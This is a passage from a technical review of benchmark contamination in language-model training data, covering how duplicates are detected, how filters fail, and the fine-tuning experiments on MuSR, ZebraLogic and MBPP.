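| Task | "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." | A function whose comments describe a list that may contain other lists, and a flat list as the result |
| Method | Keeps a stack of unfinished pieces, takes elements from the end, and reverses the result | Goes through the list from the start and calls itself on each inner list |
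| Result for [1, [2, [3]], 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |

The two share almost no wording, but anyone who can write the second function can solve the test problem. It is also a standard exercise that might well appear in a beginner's course. Tasks like this are so common that a developer could hardly keep all duplicates out of a large collection of code.

Other pairs are more debatable. MBPP number 125 asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. A solver can turn the first problem into the second by writing +1 for each 0 and −1 for each 1, so that 10010 becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, with a largest sum of 2. The training solution then gives the answer, so whether this pair counts as a duplicate depends on how easily the learner makes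 that conversion.

Such cases matter a good deal for the headline figures. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort confirmed pairs by form:

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces (1,150 pairs) | MBPP (1,200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
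| The complementary question | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, identical algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Nearly two thirds of the CodeForces pairs are in the last row, where the definitions of contamination differ most. Counting only copies, paraphrases and translations would give a figure lower than 75.9%. The table doesn't show how much lower, because one test problem can have several duplicates of different forms.

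The judge's mistakes also affect the count. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The first judge recognized at least 96% of those that stated the same task, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case or component of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any non-duplicate category. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds.

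That conclusion needs some care, because a problem counts as duplicated if even one of its 100 candidates passes. The first judge accepted 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. If its errors were independent, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99% chance of at least one false match. The second judge was meant to remove these errors, so the figures depend on how well it did so. On CodeForces, the first judge accepted none of the related or unrelated pairs, but the hand-labelled sample had only 23 problems per category.

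Counting only each problem's closest match is more reliable, because the judge has fewer chances to err. By this count, about 90% of MBPP problems and 28.4% of CodeForces problems have a duplicate. A 5% error rate on one candidate per problem could not produce either figure. Nearly all MBPP problems therefore have duplicates however the results are interpreted, while the true CodeForces figure depends more on the judge and on how a duplicate is defined.

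Searching only a sample of the training data can miss duplicates. If the full early-stage collection holds ten duplicates of a problem, a 1% sample has about a 90% chance of missing all of them. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of long murder mysteries, in such a sample. This is weak evidence that any one mystery has no duplicates in the full collection. But if all 250 mysteries had ten duplicates each, the sample should have contained duplicates of about 24 of them, so finding none suggests that the benchmark as a whole is fairly clean.

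Newer training collections may well contain more duplicates, because developers now use language models to rewrite existing text on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models whose training data includes roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Its developers publish this data too, so it can be searched in the same way.

### Why a similarity threshold cannot replace the judge

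No simple threshold on embedding similarity works well enough to replace judging the pairs. In the Olmo 3 search, fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A filter set at 0.8 would therefore delete many non-duplicates, and a lower setting would delete many more.

Among the 0.1% of training items most similar to a given MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates of it. From this, Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that 0.04% of all training items duplicate any one problem.

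Published filters do far worse on these pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several and measured what share of the confirmed duplicates each would remove:

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4's match of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's match of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
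| MinHash (0.8 or more) with 13-gram overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detector for copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Embeddings made for code (0.8 or more) | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removes more than about 6.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the string filters. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, so the pairs are partly what such a filter misses, and the percentages would probably be higher on unfiltered data. Most of the pairs also take forms that a string filter was never meant to catch. Still, the table shows that a statement like "we removed all 13-gram matches" is almost no evidence that reworded problems were removed.

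Filtering can also miss exact copies. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid of facts, such as who owns which pet. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of these puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. For grids of 4 × 4 and larger, the share was about 70% or more. Olmo 3's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score, and have since fixed the error. The duplicates were found because the developers publish their data, so this case is not evidence that other developers' data is cleaner.

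### Where developers draw the line

Developers' written rules for what to delete differ widely. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a report on a model that writes proofs for the proof software Lean, has one of the narrowest. For Lean theorems, the developers remove comments, proofs and the theorem's name before looking for exact matches with the benchmarks. For problems in ordinary language, the complete statement must match. They review approximate matches manually and do not automatically count them as contamination, so the 4-and-7 problem would stay unless a reviewer objected.

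The confirmed matches made up at most 11.55 million tokens, or 0.034% of the model's 33.7 billion training tokens at that stage. This percentage is a poor guide to the effect on a score, because it is a share of the training data rather than the test. At 100 tokens per exercise, 11.55 million tokens could hold MBPP's 257 test problems about 450 times over. *daVinci-Prover* also counts the overlaps for each benchmark separately, which is more useful.

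*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of models for Arabic, acknowledges that its filter misses translated and paraphrased test items. This is a serious gap for models trained on more than one language. The training data also included the official practice questions of three benchmarks, with written explanations added. Benchmark makers publish such questions for training, so this breaks no rule. But practice questions usually come from the same source as the test questions and may share many of their templates.

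*Arctic-SWE* (2026), which concerns models that repair software, applies a broader rule. It checks for shared repositories, the folders in which programmers keep a project, as well as shared tasks, because a model could benefit from knowing the project. In the counting example, this would be like checking whether the training data included other pages from the textbook behind the test question. The test, SWE-bench Verified, draws its tasks from 12 repositories. Only one of them, the web tool Flask, appeared in the training data. It supplied one task in each of two 7,500-task sets, and neither task was on the test.

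The developer that measured its search methods in October 2026 went further and had its judge decide whether a training item would give the model an unfair advantage. The judge picks one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning | Counts as contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | The test question or its answer, nearly word for word | Yes |
| Paraphrase | The same specific problem in other words | Yes |
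| Answer leakage | Solving the training problem yields the test answer | Yes |
| Method leakage | The same method, with other numbers or surface details | Yes |
| Style overlap | The same topic or format only | No |
| No contamination | Unrelated | No |

It also rates severity from 0 (harmless to keep) to 4 (must be removed). The developer deletes an item if it has one of the first four labels and a severity of 3 or 4.

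Under this scheme, the 4-and-7 problem counts as contamination because it is method leakage, but the judge's severity score determines whether it stays in the training data. The judge has no instructions on how much advantage a shared method gives. A developer could defend either keeping or removing the problem, but here a language model decides separately for each pair. The chess problem fits none of the labels well, since it shares more than a topic with the test but differs in more than surface details.

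The developer applied this to the material for the later stages of training, checking it against 30 benchmarks. It found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and for about 15% of the items in two other benchmarks. It found none for eight benchmarks, most of them recent. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese translation, some with the question changed to ask, for example, for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. If the original answer is 5/12, the new one is 17, and a model that learns to get 17 has to find 5/12 first. Such an item shares almost no wording with the test and would pass any of the string filters above. The developer says it kept these cases out of training. The judge saw only candidates selected by methods that use less compute, so it may have missed some contaminated items.

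In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 811 others, including MATH-500. An audit using Jaccard similarity on eight-character sequences found no exact copies, but 31 of the MATH-500 problems (6.2%) had a similarity of at least 0.4 to a training problem. (The paper gives 3.7%, which is closer to the share of all 811.) Eight of the 31 reached 0.7, and one reached 0.85.

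The closest pair asks for the smallest n such that all roots of an equation are n-th roots of unity, meaning numbers whose n-th power is 1. The training equation is z⁴ − z² + 1 = 0 and the test equation is z⁴ + z² + 1 = 0. One can solve both by multiplying by a well-chosen factor:

- training: (z² + 1)(z⁴ − z² + 1) = z⁶ + 1, so z⁶ = −1 and z¹² = 1, and the smallest n is 12;
- test: (z² − 1)(z⁴ + z² + 1) = z⁶ − 1, so z⁶ = 1, and the smallest n is 6.

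In another pair, the test problem asks for x² + 2.6x + 3.6 in the form (x + b)² + c, and the training problem asks the same for x² − 20x + 36. The same steps give (x + 1.3)² + 1.91 for the first and (x − 10)² − 64 for the second. In a third pair, both problems describe the same hot-air balloon held by ropes but ask for different lengths.

Yu and colleagues count none of the 31 as contamination, because none of the training answers carries over to its test problem. They conclude that their results reflect generalization, not retrieval of memorized material. The audit makes memorized answers an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out memorized methods, since a model that had memorized the steps for completing a square would also pass. One of the October 2026 judge's labels would have covered that pair.

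The size of the gains supports *LARK*'s case better than the criterion does. With one solution per training problem, its strongest model went from 56.5% to 70.2% on MATH-500. The 31 problems could account for at most 6.2 of those 13.7 points, even if the model had failed all of them before and solved all of them after. That limit doesn't cover reworded or translated duplicates, which a comparison of characters would miss. *LARK*'s main claim, that its way of choosing solutions beats other ways, is fairly safe regardless, because every method in the comparison drew on the same 5,000 problems.

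### From presence to use

Finding a duplicate in the training data does not prove that the model used it, and a model may have had help even when a search finds no duplicates. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) contains 4,027 problems made from research papers on wireless communication, each with part of an equation blanked out. The paper reports a search of a large collection of papers for 13-grams from the questions. It treats a result of zero as describing only the wording of a question, not as a guarantee that a model never saw the equation, because the search leaves out the answers and the derivations in the source papers. A model could have been trained on the source paper, which contains the full equation, without being trained on the question.

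Olmo 3's results on ZebraLogic illustrate the first point. The model scored 18% after training on sample responses, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the answer pairs, so they attribute that 10.4-point rise to better general logical reasoning. They think the last 4.5 points probably came from training on the test puzzles. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning included many other exercises, and the earlier, larger rise shows that the score could grow without copies. The copies also helped surprisingly little. The data contained at least 49.5% of the puzzles and the final model solved 32.9%, so at least 16.6% of the set was present word for word and still unsolved.

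A more systematic approach is to check whether a model does better on test problems that have near-duplicates in its training data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan did this in 2024 for two sets of programming exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, and found higher scores on problems with similar solutions in the training data. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have a duplicate, so the difference in difficulty alone could produce the same pattern.

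Suppose a model gains nothing from duplicates. It solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones. Duplicates exist for 80 of 100 easy problems and 40 of 100 hard ones.

| | Solved, with a duplicate | Solved, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard problems | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| All problems | 84 of 120 (70%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |

The model appears to do 25 percentage points better on duplicated problems, although the duplicates had no effect. The difference disappears when we compare easy problems only with easy ones and hard problems only with hard ones. CodeForces problems are well suited to this comparison because the site rates their difficulty by how human contestants do on them.

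Even when test problems are matched on difficulty, one with many duplicates probably relies on a technique that is common in the training data generally, so the model has also been trained on hundreds of problems that use it but that nobody would call duplicates. A high score could come from the duplicates or from this broader training. Separating the two effects requires comparing models trained with and without the duplicates.

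## Fine-tuning models on duplicates of real benchmarks

The most direct way to compare models trained with and without duplicates is to add the duplicates on purpose. Training a large model from scratch for this would cost too much, so researchers fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small dataset they choose. They know exactly what they added, but they may not know what the model had already learned.

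Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 on reworded test questions and tested them on the originals. A language model reworded each question until a string filter no longer matched it to the original. The 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A programming variant's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

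The scores depended on how closely the training text followed the test. On HumanEval, the programming model reached 100% after training on the test itself, 81.1% after training on reworded Python, and 48.2% after training on translations into C. On MMLU, training on reworded questions with the original answer options gave 89.9%, four points more than when the options were reworded too. We would expect this pattern if the models recognized particular questions. But each model had trained on a rewording of every question in its test, so the experiment can't show how it would have done on questions it hadn't seen in any form. Some of the rise on GSM8K, for example, may have come from practice at school arithmetic.

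Yang and colleagues also noticed that a training question and a test question in GSM8K can differ only in names and numbers. In the test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half as old as his father and twice as old as his brother. In the training question, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half as old as Alex and twice as old as Allison. Both questions ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages. Emil's father and brother will be 48 and 12 in five years, so the answer is 60 − 2 × 5 = 50. Alex and Allison will be 60 and 15 in 14 years, so the answer is 75 − 2 × 14 = 47. Yang and colleagues suspected that models trained on such pairs mostly memorize the solution, but they didn't test this.

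### Seen problems, unseen problems and a control

To compare performance on seen and unseen problems, researchers split the benchmark in half. They train a model on duplicates of one half (the seen problems) and test it on the original problems from both halves. They also test it on a control benchmark meant to measure the same ability with different problems.

| Seen half | Unseen half | Control | Likely explanation | In the counting example |
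|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Stored answers | The model has learned 401 |
| Up | Up by as much | Flat | Something that the benchmark's problems share, such as a format or a template | A procedure for "exactly one of __ and __" |
| Up | Up, but by less | Flat | Some of each | 401, and part of the procedure |
| Up | Up | Up | A technique, or a format that the control shares | Inclusion-exclusion, which also solves the chess problem |

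The second pattern is shallow generalization. If the two halves are equally hard, the difference in scores between them after training estimates how much of the improvement on the seen half comes from recall, and the improvement on the unseen half estimates how much comes from everything else.

A random split can put similar problems in both halves. If a benchmark contains twenty problems on the counting template, about ten will land in each half, and the "unseen" question about 3 and 5 then has the 4-and-7 problem among its training items. The split is good at exposing stored answers, but only the control can show whether the model learned a technique or just a procedure for one template, so the choice of control matters a great deal.

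### Results on three benchmarks

Spiesberger and colleagues applied this design to the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. That model doesn't normally reason at length before answering, so they had Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, write out the reasoning for each training problem. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the problems and this reasoning using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Each score averages eight attempts per problem.

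They made the semantic duplicates differently for each benchmark:

- MuSR's murder mysteries come from trees of facts that determine who the murderer is. A language model wrote new stories from the same trees, or from trees with some branches changed but the same solution.
- For ZebraLogic, they reworded the clues, shuffled them, or replaced whole categories (colours with shapes, so that "red" might become "square").
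- For MBPP, they produced five paraphrases of each exercise and five different Python programs that passed its tests.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The paper reports one starting score per benchmark and measures both halves against it.

| Training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | 66.0 | 66.0 | TrueDetective: 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
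| Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| Similar non-duplicates, two sets | n/a | 68.6 and 65.3 | 25.1 and 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic: none | 36.9 | 36.9 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Reworded, shuffled and substituted | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar non-duplicates | n/a | 22.9 | not reported |
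| MBPP: none | 46.4 | 46.4 | HumanEval: 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar non-duplicates | n/a | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model was trained six times on exact copies of half the stories, each with a worked solution, and then scored only 0.6 points higher on them than on the half left out of training. Recall therefore explains almost none of the 20-point rise.

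Fine-tuning on exact duplicates of MBPP problems raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, while HumanEval fell by 6.1. It looks like the model memorized the answers. Semantic duplicates added less on the seen half (8.7 points) but more on the unseen half (7.2), and HumanEval rose by 11.7.

Each MBPP score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance could easily explain the difference between the scores on the unseen half, 53.6% after fine-tuning on semantic duplicates and 48.8% after fine-tuning on exact ones. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the rise on HumanEval, which is about twice its standard error if the scores before and after are treated as independent.

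The ZebraLogic results are harder to explain. Training on exact duplicates raised scores on both halves, by 11.5 and 6.5 points. Training on reworded puzzles had very little effect, and combining all three changes lowered scores by 8 to 9 points on each half, even though these puzzles are semantic duplicates by construction. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the teacher's reasoning changed along with the puzzles, until the training data was too different from the test to help. If so, a training item can meet the definition of a duplicate and still not help the model, or even harm it.

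The ZebraLogic results support few other conclusions. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles, so many of the "unseen" ones weren't new to it. The 6.5-point gain on the "unseen" half may include answers that fine-tuning helped the model recall from that earlier training. The control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so a model could become far better at grid puzzles without improving on it.

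### Similar problems that are not duplicates

To test whether training on any related material would have raised the scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the items in its training data that had the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark problems but weren't duplicates of them. MuSR and MBPP scores barely changed, and the ZebraLogic score fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. They conclude that topical similarity alone doesn't explain the gains from duplicates.

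This evidence is weaker than it looks. The most similar items for MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and a manual review found none that resembled a MuSR problem. The experiment therefore compared training on murder mysteries with training on other kinds of text, and didn't test the effect of training on different murder mysteries. For ZebraLogic, most of the close matches were much easier puzzles, and training on them may have taught the model to stop reasoning too soon.

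The similar items also came from data that Olmo 3 had already trained on, whereas the synthetic duplicates were new to it. The paper describes Opus 4.5 writing out reasoning for the duplicates, but doesn't mention it doing the same for the similar items. So the two kinds of training may have differed in novelty and solution quality, as well as in whether the problems were duplicates.

Similarity does seem to help at a larger scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their closeness to more than 14,000 benchmark examples and keeps the closest ones for the main stage of training. Even these documents have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest benchmark example, so few of them are likely to be duplicates. (The 0.4 and the 0.5 aren't directly comparable because they come from different embedding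 models.) Selecting the data for the main stage of training is a much stronger intervention than a short round of fine-tuning, so the two findings can both be right.

### Training with a realistic share of duplicates

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues prepared three versions of a set of 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The clean version had no duplicates. The second replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen MuSR stories. The third replaced the same 500 with four exact copies of each seen story. The rate of four per 10,000 for each story matches their estimate of how often training items duplicate any one MBPP problem.

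They trained Olmo 3 and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. All three were base models, meaning they had not yet been trained on sample conversations. The table shows accuracy on MuSR after ten passes through the data, with p-values for the difference between the clean and semantic versions.

| Model | Half | Before | Clean | Semantic | Exact | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 | 0.001 |
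| | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 | <0.001 |
| | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 | <0.001 |
| | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 0.009 |

In all three models, training on semantic duplicates of one half of a benchmark raised scores on the other half by 10 to 11 points compared with clean training. Training on exact copies raised scores on the unseen half by about as much in both Qwen models.

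Qwen3.5 both recalled stories and learned more generally when trained on exact copies. It solved every seen story and 75.0% of the unseen ones, compared with 62.3% and 63.3% after clean training. Accuracy rose by 38 points on the seen half and about 12 on the unseen half, so recall probably accounts for the 26-point difference. The earlier experiment found no sign of recall on MuSR, but it used LoRA and fewer training passes, which may have left the model less able to memorize whole stories.

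The Olmo 3 result is the least reliable of the three. After five passes, the clean and semantic runs scored about the same on the unseen half, at 57.4% and 56.5% (p = 0.85). Over the next five passes, the semantic run gained 5.9 points and the clean run lost 6.4, so over half of the final gap comes from the clean run getting worse. The semantic run's final score is only 5 points above the clean run's five-pass score. Neither Qwen result has this problem, because the clean runs improved on the starting score and the semantic runs were already ahead on the unseen half after five passes (p = 0.017 and p < 0.001).

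The p-values come from comparing scores problem by problem, so they account for variation between sets of stories but not between training runs. This matters more for Olmo 3, whose p-value is 0.037, than for the Qwen models.

"Realistic" also needs some qualification. The rate comes from MBPP, while the search of Olmo 3's data found no duplicates of MuSR. The training data contained duplicates of all 125 seen stories at once, and together these made up 5% of the examples. Over ten passes, the model was trained on duplicates of each seen story 40 times. The rate is also a rough estimate. An appendix reports "tens to one hundred" duplicates per MBPP problem among some 350 million texts, where a rate of 4 in 10,000 would imply about 140,000. The smaller figure presumably counts only pairs that the judge examined.

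### What the model learned from the other half

A higher score on unseen problems can't come from recalling those problems. It could still come from familiarity with the format, a learned procedure for one template, or skill at a broader task, and the definitions of contamination differ on which of these count.

Learning the question format probably explains part of the base models' improvement. Each murder mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, which was Olmo 3's starting score. A model at that level may have some of the needed ability but be unable to apply it to a long story followed by a question. But the clean runs also trained the models to answer questions, with 10,000 examples, and their final scores were much lower, so general practice at answering wasn't enough to produce the full gain.

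A learned procedure for the template seems the more likely explanation. One program generated all the mysteries from trees with branches for means, motive, opportunity and suspicious facts. A model that learns to check each suspect for means, motive and opportunity should be able to use that method on stories from either half. Two MuSR stories are related in much the same way as the 3-and-5 and 4-and-7 problems, and a random split puts related stories in both halves.

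TrueDetective was the control for whether the model had learned anything broader, but Olmo 3 scores only 28.3% on it, and guessing gives about 24%. If the mysteries are far too hard for Olmo 3, it could become much better at reasoning about evidence and still solve almost none of them. Its flat score is compatible with learning only a narrow procedure, but also with a real but modest gain in skill. Qwen3's score on TrueDetective rose a little after training on semantic duplicates, which is some evidence of a gain in skill.

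MuSR's team-allocation problems would be a better control. They also consist of long stories generated from trees, but the solver has to assign three people to two tasks. A rise in scores on them would show that the learning went beyond murder mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues generated duplicates of these problems too, but they report fine-tuning results only for the murder mysteries.

Some of the apparent effect of duplicates may come from a stronger model showing a weaker one how to work through a mystery. Olmo 3 reached 87.1% after three passes through exact duplicates with reasoning from Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries itself. With reasoning from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%, Olmo 3 reached only 82.5%. The problems were the same in both cases, so the 4.6-point difference came from the solutions. Training Olmo 3 on Opus 4.5's reasoning for unrelated puzzles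 could separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the duplicates. Few duplicates in ordinary web data come with such good explanations, though more do in synthetic data written by strong models.

The MBPP results look most like real transfer. HumanEval scores rose more than MBPP scores, whereas they should have risen less if the semantic duplicates had only leaked information about MBPP. An earlier version of *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the duplicates were "fairly rich" and so required some generalization. This fits how the duplicates were made. A model can memorize one program for an exercise, but it is more likely to learn what the solutions have in common from five programs that use different methods and have a comment above every line. The explanation remains a guess, because the duplicates differed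 from the exact copies in number and commentary as well as in variety.

HumanEval also asks for short Python functions, so the shared format could explain some of the rise in its scores. Even so, "shallow generalization" is the wrong label for this result, and Spiesberger and colleagues accept that the gains extend to the control. The training items were duplicates of MBPP problems under the sufficiency definition, but the result would not count as contamination under ConStat's definition, because the gain on MBPP carried over in full to the related benchmark. ConStat's definition is more useful for someone who wants to know whether a model can write short Python functions. The MuSR gains deserve more suspicion because, although they support the claim that the model can solve mysteries from this generator, showing that it reasons better over long texts would require a control on which the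 model can improve.

As of early October 2026, no other group appears to have repeated these experiments. All the models are small by current standards, and fine-tuning on a few hundred duplicates may not resemble training on them when they are mixed into trillions of words.

### Giving every model the same practice

If training on problems like those in a benchmark raises scores, then comparing two models' scores partly measures which model had more of that training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer examples to the training data, or choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't regard it as misconduct, and they doubt that anyone could detect or forbid it. They propose giving every model the same training of this kind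 before testing.

They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, when developers had begun to report such methods. Newer models might score higher simply because their developers spent more computation on them, so the researchers fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used in training, c is the level of computation at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, α is the rate at which accuracy grows with computation, and ε is noise. The quantity of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones that used equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

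They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and θ became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21.

Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave the practice only to copies of the older models. These copies gained a lead like that of the newer models, and it disappeared after all the models received a further round of practice. The second experiment changed the format of the questions. In a "cloze" test, the model isn't shown a list of options, and its answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. On two other benchmarks, newer models had a large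 lead when the questions were multiple choice but no significant lead when the same questions were in cloze form. On MMLU, the lead disappeared in cloze form. Remembered answers should have helped in both formats, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice.

That explanation suits MMLU better than GSM8K. Training on some 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model more than a format, and probably makes it better at mathematics. Suppose one student has taken a course and another catches up after taking it too. This shows that the course explained the difference between them, but not that the first student had learned nothing. For someone choosing a model to use without further training, its lead before the models had equal practice may matter more.

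Equal practice doesn't remove answers a model has already memorized. A model that had memorized half of the test would still retain those answers afterwards, and its remaining lead would look like superior ability. The method corrects for unequal preparation, but detecting copies of test problems in the training data requires other methods.

The result also depends on which examples the models are fine-tuned on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their alternative trains the model on the test questions themselves, with almost no answers. The model first trains on one problem with a known answer. It then attempts each test question 32 times, and training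 rewards the attempts that match the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

One problem with a known answer can't teach much mathematics, so a large gain from this procedure suggests that the ability was already there. It raised one Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 0.6% to 40.5%. A version of the same model already trained with reinforcement learning went from 50.0% to 46.3%, so the gap between the two shrank from 49 points to 6. Among 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned versions led their base model by 27 points on average before the procedure and by almost nothing after it. (The scores before the procedure come from other papers, which may have tested under different conditions.) The procedure also raised the correlation between models' results on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the multiple-choice MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. This supports the suspicion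 that format explained much of Phi-2's odd pair of scores.

Wang and Heckel also ran a split-half check. They trained several models on 250 of the MATH-500 questions, and each model then scored about the same on those questions as on the other 250. So, as on MuSR, the training did more than fit the models to particular questions, but here it used no teacher and almost no correct answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, kept its lead after all the models had trained on the task. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning beyond what familiarity with the task provides. This makes it more plausible that Olmo 3 learned something from Opus 4.5's reasoning in the MuSR experiment that training on the task alone would not have taught it.

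However, the split-half check cannot detect contamination from before the experiment. MATH-500 is an old benchmark, and one developer found matches for a quarter of it in its own training data. If the Qwen models had seen many of the problems in their original training, practice might have helped them recall solutions as well as apply real skill. Both halves would have been equally familiar, so the scores would still have matched. Ruling this out requires problems that the model cannot have seen before the experiment.

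## Experiments with artificial problems whose templates are known

Such problems can come from a generator, a program that fills templates with random names and numbers and computes the correct answers. Its author therefore knows exactly which templates a model trained on, and can separately test three things: new numbers in a familiar template, a new template that needs a familiar technique, and a problem that needs a new technique. If a model has practised inclusion-exclusion only on questions like the one about 3 and 5, the 4-and-7 question tests it on new numbers, and the chess question tests it on a new template. A problem that inclusion-exclusion can't solve would show whether the model can find another technique.

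### New symbols in a familiar template

For the easiest of these tests there is a mathematical proof. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, analyse the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They define a template as a string in which each position holds either an ordinary symbol or a wildcard, which is a labelled blank written as a Greek letter. A substitution map s assigns a symbol to each wildcard, and different wildcards must get different symbols. A string x matches a template z if

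x = sub(z, s)

for some map s that uses no symbol already present in z. The template ααβST matches QQRST, for example. It doesn't match QQQST, because α and β would both have to become Q, or QQSST, because S is already in the template.

A template task assigns a numerical label to each template. The smallest interesting task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. A model might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, and then have to give +1 for CC and −1 for CD, although its training data contained neither C nor D. Remembering the four training strings does not help, because the label depends only on whether the two symbols are the same.

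The theorem bounds the model's error on any string x that matches one of the training templates z:

|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C √(log(1/δ) / n) + C √(1/ρ)

Here f̂(x) is the trained model's output, f*(z) is the correct label and n is the number of training strings. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where c and C are constants that depend on the templates, their labels and the network's settings. Diversity is measured by ρ, which is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol appears as a filling in any one template. If a single wildcard takes each of 1,000 symbols equally often, ρ is 1,000. If one symbol appears in half of the strings made from some template, ρ is at most 2, and the bound stays above 0.7 × C however many strings the model trains on.

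The proof also assumes that there are finitely many templates, that each ends in a fixed marker, and that no string matches two of them. The network is an idealized transformer with one layer and unlimited width, and training adjusts only its final set of weights, leaving the others at their random starting values. No developer trains a language model this way, but the result counters an old objection that neural networks can't learn relations between symbols at all. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that the objection is correct for an older design, the fully connected network, regardless of the amount of training data.

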